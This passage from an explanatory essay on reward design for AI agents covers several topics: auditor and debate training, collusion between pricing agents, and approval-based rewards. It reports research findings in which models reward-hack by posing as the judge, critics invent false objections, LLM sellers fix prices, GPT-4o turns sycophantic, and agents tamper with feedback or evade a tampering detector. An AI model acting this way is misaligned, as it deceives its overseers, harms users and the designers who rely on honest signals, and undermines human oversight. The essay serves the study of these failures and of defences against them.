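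Agarwal and colleagues think this happened as the theory predicts, with the auditor abstaining once correct programs became common. That may be only part of the explanation, because about 60% of the solver's samples on held-out tasks were still wrong at the end. Writing a valid test that exposes a particular bug is hard for a small model, and under these rewards an auditor that often fails at it also does best to abstain.

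The other two comparison runs gave the solver zero reward for both abstaining and writing a wrong program, so it lost nothing by guessing. Some of the bandit algorithm's advantage must come from rewarding abstention, which all eight of its schedules do. But rewarding abstention is not enough by itself. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of the validation samples. Its hallucination rate was 0.010, but it solved almost nothing.

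The solver trained with changing rewards abstained more selectively. When Agarwal and colleagues removed its option to abstain, it answered incorrectly on 86% of the tasks where it would have abstained, compared with 58% of all tasks.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems not used in training, the adaptive method's hallucination rate was 0.5675, against 0.84 for the fixed rewards of 0 or 1. Its solver was also right more often when it answered, but it abstained so much that it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained on the fixed rewards. By the designer's table of values, it did worse than the original, untrained model. The balance between answering and abstaining that it had learned on easier problems did not suit harder ones.

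These results come from one training run per variant, so chance could account for some of the differences. It is also unclear why changing the rewards helped. At the end of training, the algorithm's estimates for the eight schedules were between 0.260 and 0.278, with the default schedule third, so no schedule was clearly better than the rest. The benefit might come from the algorithm's choices, from simply varying the schedule, or from early rounds under schedules that punish wrong answers more heavily. Runs that switched schedules at random, or kept one of the other seven throughout, would help distinguish these explanations.

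Most of the improvement seems to be in the solver. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training and measured the average value to the designer. The untrained pair scored −0.053. Using the trained auditor with the untrained solver raised this to 0.085, and using the trained solver with the untrained auditor raised it to 0.176. With both trained, it was 0.213. The auditor's tests were also little help in repairing programs. When the solver revised its programs after seeing them, it fixed 10 and broke 13.

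### Keeping the auditor awake

Tests settled every dispute in this experiment. For tasks without tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose a judge, perhaps a person, who reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share ρ (rho) of those it doesn't. Neither agent knows in advance which unflagged answers the judge will see. If the judge finds an error that the auditor didn't flag, both agents can lose reward, so leaving an error unflagged now carries a risk.

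Random review alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the judge reviews 5% of the rest, and the judge condemns 90% of the wrong answers it sees and 10% of the right ones. A wrong answer then leads to a penalty 55.8% of the time and a right one 1.5% of the time. With Ω = 1, the penalty gap must exceed 1.8 to deter the solver. If the auditor never flags anything, those chances drop to 4.5% and 0.5%, and the gap must exceed 25. If the auditor flags right answers more often than wrong ones, there may be no penalty large enough to deter the solver.

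A designer can also plant errors so that the auditor still has something to find. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional tests with deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. If the reward for a catch in the earlier example rises to 10, an audit yields a net gain on average as long as at least about 8% of the answers are wrong. Planting that many errors gives the auditor a reason to keep working even when the solver makes no mistakes. The auditor must not be able to tell the planted errors from real ones, and the designer has to pay for the extra audits.

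### Debate

In *debate training*, the auditor is a critic that argues against the solver's answer, and a judge reads both and decides who is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model acts as judge and its verdicts serve as the reward.

The judge votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six votes go to the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the agents can't both gain by colluding.

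A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Kenton and colleagues did not train. They chose a weaker judge to imitate a future in which an older model supervises a newer one. Working alone, the judge solved 67% of the held-out competition mathematics problems. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues used the problems' known answers only to measure accuracy.

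When the solver trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy the solver lost by training on the judge's verdicts instead of the true answers.

The gain of two percentage points is small, but Kenton and colleagues care more that it lasted, because on a task without known answers nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

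The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic, even as the solver's reward kept rising, but remained stable for much longer with one.

Transcripts show that in runs without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not pick up these tricks late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

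### Why a dishonest critic can still help

A critic helps the solver learn if it widens the gap between what right and wrong solutions earn. Suppose the solver earns 1 when the judge accepts its solution and 0 otherwise. If the judge accepts 95% of right solutions and 85% of wrong ones without a critic, a right solution earns on average only 0.10 more than a wrong one. If a critic's objections lower these rates to 80% and 30%, the difference grows to 0.50, even though the judge rejects more right solutions than before. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the difference shrinks to 0.05.

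This last case is roughly what happened in Kenton and colleagues' early trials. The critic wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge tended to believe because of their length, and the critic won on almost every problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic also has the advantage of going second, because it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

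The remedy was to limit the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. This worked, but a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error to a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to fool the judge unless the designer restrains it.

The standard prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour. The critic stopped conceding because objecting could earn it a higher reward. It gets 0 if it concedes that a correct solution is correct and all eight votes go to the solver, but 0.125 if it complains about the wording of the problem and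 wins a single vote. Such complaints sometimes earned a fraction of the reward, though they seldom won a majority of the votes.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind a critic that lies, as long as the solver learns the right things. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Only the solver's first answer matters after training, because the developer discards the rest of the debate. They are less happy with the critic's style, which included capital letters, bold type and claims of "catastrophic" flaws.

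Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic had made no difference with the stronger judge, but it made the weaker judge more reliable and the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger one.

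The size of these effects is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues ran the solver alone three times, the debate four times with varying word limits and prompts, and the version with true answers once. In their statistics, they treat several attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to improve the solver's answers. Slower training would delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

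### A less encouraging result

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and saw the judge get worse. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve problems from MATH, an older set of competition questions, and to criticise the solutions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose more during training than it did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with a second round, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

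In both results, the critic learned to attack solutions whether or not they were correct, and the solver still improved. Wells and colleagues' solver could keep learning as long as wrong solutions fared even worse than right ones. The results differ in whether the judge stayed reliable.

Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems may explain this. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, which they suspect is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a critic that objects only to real errors wins about 5% of its debates, and nearly all further gains have to come from false objections. Kenton and colleagues' solver was wrong about a quarter of the time even at its best, so their critic could win much more often by finding real mistakes. If this explanation is right,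 their critic should also turn to false objections as the solver improves.

The word limits probably mattered too, since Kenton and colleagues' critic also took over when it had no limit. The critic spoke last in both experiments, so that can't be the whole explanation. The teams also used different models and training methods, and Wells and colleagues showed results from a single random seed. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

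*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debates between models that had no debate training. A critic improved the judge's verdicts only if the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone. The judge also had to check the critic's view rather than just summarise it.

Whether the critic needs training is less clear. Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from critics that stayed fixed while the solver learned. In an experiment they cite, which imitated training by picking the best of many sampled answers, improving the critic also added little. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained both agents in a related game, where one argues for a claim and the other estimates how likely it is to be true. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but the agents still fell into degenerate strategies, so training may not find an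 equilibrium in which honesty is rewarded even when one exists.

### Who pays for a false alarm

In Agarwal and colleagues' game, an auditor that accuses an honest solver loses r_fp, and the solver loses nothing once the audit clears it. In a debate, the critic never loses reward, even for a false objection. If the judge believes the objection, the critic gains exactly what the solver loses. If the judge doesn't, the critic gets 0, the same as if it had conceded.

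The two designs therefore fail in opposite ways as the solver improves. An auditor penalized for false alarms has fewer errors to find and eventually stops reporting any, so the remaining errors go uncaught. A critic with no such penalty keeps objecting, and more of its objections are false.

| | Solver and auditor | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for silence about a right answer | About 0 | About 0 |
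| Reward for a false alarm | A loss | 0 if the judge rejects it, up to 1 if the judge believes it |
| Who loses if a false alarm succeeds | The designer, if the final review is also wrong | The solver |
| What happens when errors become rare | The auditor stops looking | The critic invents errors |

Which failure is worse depends on whether the auditor is used after training. If the developer discards it, its false objections never reach a user, and they do limited harm as long as right answers still get more reward than wrong ones. If the auditor goes on to check work for customers, every false alarm delays good work, and people may learn to ignore the auditor. Penalizing false alarms then makes more sense, together with planted errors or random review to keep the auditor active.

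It is hard to penalise a debate critic for false alarms, because someone has to recognise them. Suppose the critic gets 1 if its objection persuades the judge, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 for conceding. It should then object only when its chance of persuading the judge is above 50%, which would discourage weak objections. But a critic that can talk the judge out of a correct solution 80% of the time would still gain 0.6 on average by objecting to it.

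Known answers could fill this gap on some training questions. Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking a solution or defending it, but the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded the same model just for saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well, so its trouble was in convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

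## Collusion between agents whose rewards are linked

*Collusion* is coordination between agents that raises their rewards at the designer's expense. Linked rewards often let several agents gain at once, which gives them a reason to collude. For example, a designer can't rely on an auditor that gains by staying silent about the agent it audits. Contests such as debate are an exception, because one agent's gain is the other's loss.

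In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but several agents may still gain by changing theirs together. Clarke's rule, which charges each agent for the harm its presence does to the others, has the same weakness.

Suppose a job is worth +1 to agent A, +1 to agent B and −5 to agent C. The total is −3, so the job should not run. If A alone reports +10, the job runs, but A pays 4 because the others' reported total falls from 0 to −4. A ends with −3. If A and B both report +10, the reported total is 15. Without A's report it would still be 5, so the job would run anyway and A pays nothing. The same is true of B, so A and B each end with 1, while C loses 5.

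Neither A nor B gains by breaking this agreement, because the job still runs if the other keeps to it. Neither loses by breaking it either, but the other would then have to pay 4, so each depends on the other.

Groves's original rule is even more vulnerable, because each agent receives the total the others report. When both report +10, A ends with 1 + 10 − 5 = 6, and every further point B reports gives A another point.

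Large rewards for honest reports can have the same effect. In the earlier example of two security monitors, each monitor scores an average of 2/3 of Λ if both are honest. If both always report suspicious traffic, each scores 7/9 of Λ, and the designer tells them to cut the connection every time, which is the outcome they already preferred. Raising Λ increases what a monitor loses by lying alone, but also what both gain by lying together. The monitors must trust each other, though, because one that sees normal traffic could score Λ by reporting it.

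Coordination can also help the designer. In the earlier example of a penalty on disagreement, two agents with opposite biases end up on either side of θ, each 0.1 away, because each ignores the penalty it causes the other. If they could agree on their actions, both would do better by moving to about 0.05 from θ, and the designer's loss would fall from 0.02 to about 0.006.

### The supervisor and the worker

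The economics of side agreements begins with an employer who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that such organisations lose information because supervisors and workers form coalitions. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains the model Tirole published in 1986.

The worker knows whether conditions are good or bad, while the employer sees only the output. In good conditions the worker could work less and blame bad conditions, so the employer has to offer a bonus for working hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions are good, and reporting it lets the employer withhold the bonus. The supervisor can hide this proof but cannot forge it. On a fixed salary, the supervisor loses nothing by hiding it, so if the bonus is worth 10 to the worker, any bribe below 10 leaves both the worker and the supervisor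 better off.

The employer can prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor 10 for disclosing proof. If proof turns up 30% of the time, this reward averages 3. A supervisor who is indifferent to risk will accept a salary 3 lower, so the employer loses nothing. A supervisor who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept an uncertain income. The employer can also reduce the worker's bonus, which leaves the worker less to offer as a bribe but also less reason to work hard. In Tirole's solution, the employer does both, and each reduces profit.

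An AI designer can reward disclosure without spending money, but the reward still has to exceed whatever the other agent can offer for silence. Tirole notes that such hidden payments are mostly not money. For instance, workers repay a lenient foreman by not causing trouble, and defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with. Linked rewards can allow similar payments, because if two agents' reports affect each other's rewards, each can repay leniency with a favourable report.

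### Why secrets between colluders help the designer

A bribe is harder to arrange when the two sides know different things. Suppose hiding the proof is worth either 4 or 10 to the worker, with equal chance, and only the worker knows which. The worker will always agree to pay 4 but will agree to pay 10 only half the time, which gives the supervisor an average of 5. The supervisor therefore asks for 10, and the deal fails whenever hiding the proof is worth only 4, even though a supervisor who knew this would have asked for less and both sides could have gained.

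Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, build on this effect. In their model, a supervisor is useless to the employer if they know the worker's costs exactly, because the two then act as a single agent, or if they know nothing about those costs. The best supervisor is therefore only partly informed. Colluders in the model can enforce their agreement, so it gives an upper limit on what collusion can achieve.

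Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, analysed *collusion-proof* mechanisms, which leave agents no profitable side agreement to make. They found that the designer can prevent collusion between two agents without loss if the agents' private information is unrelated. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, showed that when the information is correlated, the best collusion-proof mechanism departs from the efficient outcome.

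A designer can use Bergemann and colleagues' large rewards for honest reports to exploit even a slight correlation, but only if the agents act separately. In Laffont and Martimort's model, where agents can collude, a slight correlation helps the designer only slightly.

Another approach is to make colluders bear the cost of their collusion. *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) gives the example of a buyer with two possible suppliers, whose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In an ordinary auction, the lower bidder does the job and receives the higher bid, which averages 2/3. If the suppliers collude, the loser bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

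Che and Kim's alternative pays 2/3 to the *higher* bidder, who must then pay the lower bidder its bid to do the job. The buyer pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers agree. The suppliers together keep 2/3 minus the cost of the work, so they do best if the cheaper one does it, as the buyer would want. Che and Kim extend this method to many other settings, though it generally needs more than two agents when their information is correlated.

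A team reward based on measured results has a similar advantage, because the agents can raise their rewards together only by improving the results or corrupting the measurement.

### What changes when the agents are AI systems

In these theories, colluders have to overcome private information and mistrust. Both obstacles may be smaller for two copies of one model. If each copy can predict what the other knows and how it will respond, an auditor that shares the worker's weights could resemble the fully informed supervisor. This is an inference from the theories, which are about people and firms.

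Shared weights can also lead agents to coordinate without any agreement. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* models two sellers who take pricing advice from the same AI, which its developer retrains on the results. High prices can become established once the AI's outputs follow its underlying tendency closely enough.

Such a threshold can arise in the earlier prisoner's dilemma if cooperating means charging a high price. Sellers earn 3 each if both charge a high price and 1 each if both charge a low price. If only one charges a low price, that seller earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose the model gives both sellers the same advice with probability f. Advice to charge a high price earns 3f on average, and advice to charge a low price earns f + 5(1 − f). When f exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, advice to charge a high price earns more, so training would reinforce it.

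Agents that share no rewards can also coordinate if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each seller keeps its price high until the other undercuts it, then charges a low price permanently. A seller that undercuts gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction δ (delta) of the one before, those later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ). They outweigh the gain when δ is above ½, so patient sellers can keep prices high without communicating.

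### Coordination without messages

This is *tacit* coordination, in which agents adjust to each other's behaviour without discussing it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) reported it in a simpler kind of learning program, pricing algorithms that used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts for a limited time before gradually returning to cooperation.

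*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models, which need no such training. Two copies of GPT-4 each set one seller's price in every round. Each copy saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself but not for the other. Their instructions were to seek long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices and profits were consistently above the *competitive level*, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

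The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents told not to take actions that undermine profitability earned profits close to those of a monopolist owning both firms. Agents reminded that lower prices usually lead to more sales set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues compared the versions over 21 runs of 300 rounds each. They later found similar results with GPT-5.2 and in auctions where the winner pays its own bid.

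The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding price wars, the agent set a substantially higher price than in the original run.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because an agent may be bad at the task. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents approached the competitive outcome less well than markets of people, and it treats collusion as only one possible reason. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested its agents' competence first. The agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, set prices within 5% of the best price for a monopolist and of the competitive price for a single round. Two agents told to care only about the near future charged competitive prices, while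 two patient ones charged 22% more. This pattern fits the theory of repeated games better than it fits incompetence.

All these language models received their goals through instructions, and none of the experiments trained them on linked rewards. The results therefore show what models already tend to do when coordination is advantageous. Training on linked rewards might strengthen or weaken that tendency.

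### Explicit agreements

Agents that can send messages may agree on a price outright. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer formed cartels through an optional chat channel. They had instructions to maximise profit, with no suggestion that they collude. One seller proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a channel in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. A unit was worth 80 to each seller and 100 to each buyer, so the researchers took 90 as the competitive price. Another model scored the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination, without seeing their messages.

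Sellers that could message each other coordinated much more and asked for higher, more similar prices. The effect on actual trades was less clear. Over ten sessions in each condition, the average trade price was 90.5 with messages and 87.7 without, and the margins of error overlapped. Asking for more doesn't raise earnings if buyers refuse to pay, and the sellers with messages earned less in total, 451 against 613, although these figures varied widely between sessions.

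Pressure had a stronger effect than the chat channel. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy margins, the average trade price rose to 96.3.

### Remedies

**Varied agents.** Keppo and colleagues tested several ways of making the sellers less alike, and also varied their number.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
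| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
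| Five patient language models | 3% |

Differences in patience and data weakened coordination, as the theory predicts. A short-sighted seller gives less weight to future punishment, and a seller with poor data can't reliably tell when its rival has undercut it. Differences in size did not weaken coordination, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Agrawal and colleagues found that mixing models from different developers did little to reduce it. With three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, the average trade price was between those of the two unmixed groups, and total profit was the highest of the three. So a designer can't assume that two models will fail to coordinate just because they differ in developer or size.

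**More agents.** In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, three sellers charged more than two, and adding sellers lowered prices only from the fourth onwards. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, added a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level. He used DeepSeek-V3.1 with Fish and colleagues' more collusive instructions, and measured prices on an index that is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. The index fell from 0.57 to −0.37, which is below even the competitive level for a market with such a seller. Part of this drop comes from ordinary competition for customers, and a designer with only two agents on a task may have no natural role for a third.

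Garra also subtracted expected damages from the sellers' profits, deducting more the longer a seller overcharged and the further prices rose above the competitive level. The index fell to 0.08, although the agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. A warning that a regulator was monitoring the market left the index higher, at 0.24. Garra ran each condition only seven times, and the penalty requires the designer to know what the competitive price would be.

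Warnings can also fail when agents have stronger incentives to collude. Agrawal and colleagues told sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their licences if they colluded. This lowered the average trade price from 90.5 to 86.2. But when the sellers also received the chief executive's threat, the price was 96.2, almost the same as with the threat alone.

**Limits on communication.** Removing the chat channel reduced coordination between sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' auction, and after the first ten rounds they stopped asking for more than the competitive price. However, Fish and colleagues' sellers kept prices high without any channel, so removing communication works against explicit agreements but may not prevent tacit coordination.

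**Random matching.** Tirole recommended short relationships and outside auditors because favours are harder to return when people won't meet again. In the repeated pricing game, suppose two sellers stay together after each round with probability r, and new partners know nothing of each other's past. Punishment then deters undercutting only if rδ is at least ½, where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.9, replacing partners more than about 44% of the time would make undercutting profitable.

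The pricing and auction experiments with language models kept the same agents together throughout each run, so they did not test random matching. Random matching also can't remove coordination that comes from shared weights, because an agent's new partner may be another copy of the same model.

**Rewards for reporting a partner.** Paying an agent to report its partner applies Tirole's reward for disclosure to equals, and these experiments did not test it either. In the Clarke example, A and B each gain 1 by lying, so a reward of 2 for proving that the other agreed to lie would tempt either to report the other. The partner's penalty should be larger than the reward, say 3, or the two could profit by staging an offence and having one report the other. The designer also needs evidence that agents can't forge, such as a complete record of their messages, because rewarding unsupported accusations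 would encourage false ones. Tacit coordination may leave no such evidence, since each agent can truthfully say that it only responded to the other's prices.

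## Human approval as a reward

Agents that score, audit or pay one another can all gain from the same deception. A designer can make this harder by basing rewards on a person's judgement. An agent receives an *approval reward* when an overseer judges its action good, whatever the action later leads to. This gives the agent a reason to do what the overseer wants, but also to influence what the overseer sees and believes.

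### From judgement to reward

The simplest approval reward is a rating, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Training a language model takes far more ratings than people can give, so developers usually collect a limited number and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how people would rate other outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

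Raters often compare two answers instead of rating one. The reward model then gives each answer a score. If one answer scores d higher than another, the model predicts that a rater will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). An answer that raters prefer 75% of the time should therefore score log 3, or about 1.1, higher than the other. This is true whatever the raters' reasons are. If three raters in four prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the wrong answer scores about 1.1 higher, and training makes answers like it more common.

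In longer tasks, an overseer can judge each step, which tells the agent more about where it went wrong. But most training methods also credit each step with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that the agent then learns steps that look good to the overseer and lead to a high final reward, even if it earns that reward in a way the overseer would reject.

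### Approving the plan or the result

An overseer can judge an action before or after seeing what it led to. Suppose a coding agent has to free up disk space and proposes deleting old backups. An overseer who rates the proposal will probably object. One who rates only the result sees a server with plenty of space and may not notice for months that the backups are gone. But seeing the result can also correct an overseer's mistake, because a plan that sounded sensible may turn out badly.

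The idea of rewarding an agent according to its overseer's advance judgement goes back to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval-directed agents*. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains its appeal with an argument by Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the rating it will eventually receive can gain by first deceiving or manipulating the rater. If the agent instead chooses plans by what the rater thinks of them now, a plan to brainwash the rater scores badly because the brainwashing hasn't happened yet.

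### How agents game approval

*Sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear, is an easy way to win approval. A model that agrees with a user's mistaken belief may get a better rating than one that corrects it. A model can also learn to make its wrong answers harder to recognise. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback made models' wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. The same year, Williams and colleagues described manipulation and deception by models trained on users' feedback.

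An agent may also get higher ratings by changing the person who gives them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. Over time, it could learn behaviour that makes the user easier to please or more inclined to give high ratings. The ratings would be sincere but would no longer measure what the user originally wanted.

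The best-known case of sycophancy began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

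OpenAI later blamed part of the problem on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company wrote that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has a weight of 1 − w, the total reward is 0.8 − 0.2w for the honest answer and 0.5 + 0.4w for the flattering one. The flattering answer gets the higher total once w exceeds ½, even though the honest answer still scores 0.3 higher on the main reward.

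Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that the ratings and other changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial but may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because it got good user ratings in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different users. Those tests were unlikely to expose the problem because they relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

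Users generally rate an answer before acting on it, so they approve it before seeing the result. Approval in advance keeps an agent from being rewarded for a result that looks good but isn't, but it doesn't help if the overseer prefers the wrong answer from the start.

### Interfering with another agent's feedback

When several agents learn from people, one agent may gain by influencing a person another agent is learning from. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* gives an example in which two people each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines. The two people want different proportions of two vaccine types, and the assistants have to infer these preferences from what the people say. One assistant can poison the other assistant's user, who then gives no feedback. The second assistant never learns what its user wanted, so the first has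 more influence over the final mix.

The proposed remedy is to build each assistant to assume that all people want similar things. What the other person says is then also evidence about what the assistant's own user wants, and the assistant would lose that evidence by silencing them. Suppose the first assistant gets a reward of 10 for guessing correctly what its user wants and 0 otherwise, and listening to the other person raises its chance of guessing correctly from 70% to 90%. Listening then adds 2 to its expected reward, so it won't silence the other person for a gain of 1.

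However, a commenter on the essay calls this "a temporary solution at best". Once the assistant is 99% sure what its own user wants, listening is worth at most 0.1, and the assistant again does better by silencing the other person. The essay also lists this drawback, and its author replies that it might help to keep the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling preferences as changing over time. The assumption may also be false. Another commenter points out that an assistant with many people to learn from could listen to enough of them to be confident and then manipulate the rest.

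The essay also proves that manipulation can make human feedback uninformative. If a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it chooses, and doesn't care which preferences it pairs with which behaviour, then the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences. Even the possibility of manipulation can have this effect, because an observer who can't rule it out doesn't know what the behaviour means.

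### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues study *tampering*, in which an agent changes the feedback it receives instead of earning better feedback. Suppose an agent can either work, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. An agent that receives a rating for each action it takes gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

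An overseer could prevent this by rating every action before the agent takes it, since the button can't alter a rating that has already arrived. But the agent would have to wait for a person at each step. Decoupled approval achieves much the same result without the wait. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action. It takes one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust how often the agent chooses the rated action.

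If the agent presses the button with probability p, the button adds an average of 10p to the rating, whichever action the agent asked about. Working therefore gets an average rating of 1 + 10p and pressing gets 10p, a difference of 1, which is the same as without tampering. Training shifts the policy towards actions with higher ratings, so raising every rating by the same amount has no effect on average.

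This argument depends on the overseer's original ratings being accurate and on tampering changing every rating in a given situation by the same amount. The second condition fails if an action improves only its own ratings. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. Suppose pressing the button persuades the overseer that pressing is worth 10 more, but doesn't affect the rating of working. Pressing then averages 10p and working averages 1, so pressing has the higher average once p exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the method might still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions, but they have not proved it. Persuasion often takes this form, which limits how far decoupling can protect a human rater.

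The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw differed from the true value by more than 10 at any point.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
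| The same, with a penalty when a detector spots tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards that the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Uesato and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, and the approval rows show results from one of them. With the other, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Judging by the last row, about 6% of episodes involve tampering even when the agent has nothing to gain by it.

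The detector caught nearly all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from approval itself, and decoupling adds a smaller gain. This is partly because the approval was unusually good. Uesato and colleagues generated it with a network trained on the true rewards instead of collecting ratings from people. The agent also tried to maximise only the rating of its next action, so it had no reason to look for the blocks, but it tampered when its route to the apples took it past them.

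### Optimising one step at a time

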